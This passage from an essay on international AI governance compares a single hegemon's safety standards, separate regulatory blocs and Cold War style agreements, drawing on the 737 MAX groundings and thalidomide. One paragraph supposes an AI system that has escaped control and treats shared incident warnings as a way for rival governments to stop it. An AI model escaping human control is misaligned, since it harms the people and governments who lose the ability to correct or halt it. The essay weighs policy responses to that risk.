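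A single standard can also be poor. Most countries had relied on the American regulator's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, the European Union a day later, and the United States the day after that. If the American regulator had been the only one, airlines might have kept flying the plane for longer. An AI hegemon would have no such check unless other countries kept their own testing institutes.

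Other countries may also expect a leader's rules to serve the leader. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times, argues that the United States is using the AI talks to promote global rules that would keep other nations at a permanent disadvantage. He offers no evidence from the talks, and the United States has mostly opposed global AI rules. But a country that had just lost a war would have more reason to suspect this, even of a sensible safety rule.

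The hegemon could set standards faster because it would not need 60 ratifications, and it could enforce them by refusing chips to anyone who broke them. If the danger were urgent and the hegemon understood it correctly, a rule imposed within months might do more good than a fair agreement reached years later.

### If several blocs wrote their own

Separate blocs would probably start from the approaches they have now. The United States relies mostly on voluntary promises. The European Union has a binding AI law, although Tanner and colleagues report that it has delayed the rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. Companies that want European customers have to follow that law wherever they are based. If trade between the blocs stopped, the law would lose its influence abroad.

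Closed borders would also stop AI companies from moving to blocs with weaker safety rules. Ship owners can avoid strict rules by registering their vessels in countries with light regulation. Military rivalry could still lead governments to weaken their AI safety rules.

When countries have different safety rules, comparing their results can show which rules work. Around 1960, doctors in West Germany, Britain and many other countries prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women. Frances Kelsey, an American regulator, kept the drug off the US market because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. It caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children, few of them American, and governments later tightened their drug laws. The lesson spread because doctors and regulators read reports from other countries, which isolated blocs couldn't do.

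The rules that hostile blocs could agree on would probably resemble those the Cold War rivals accepted. Those rules required little sacrifice from either side, and each side could either verify the other's compliance from outside or follow the rules safely even if the other cheated. Sharing warnings about an AI system that had escaped control fits this description fairly well. A government might hesitate to admit the accident, but it would gain from a rival's help in stopping the system. Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches also requires little sacrifice, and a country benefits from doing so whatever its rival does, though outsiders could not verify it.

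A limit on large training runs would be much harder to establish than an incident channel, because it would restrict the programs that the blocs were competing over. It would probably need inspections like those the superpowers could not agree on in 1963, or a hegemon strong enough to insist on them. An incident channel needs neither, and if American and Chinese officials had used one for several years before a catastrophe, the survivors would at least know whom to call and what to report.
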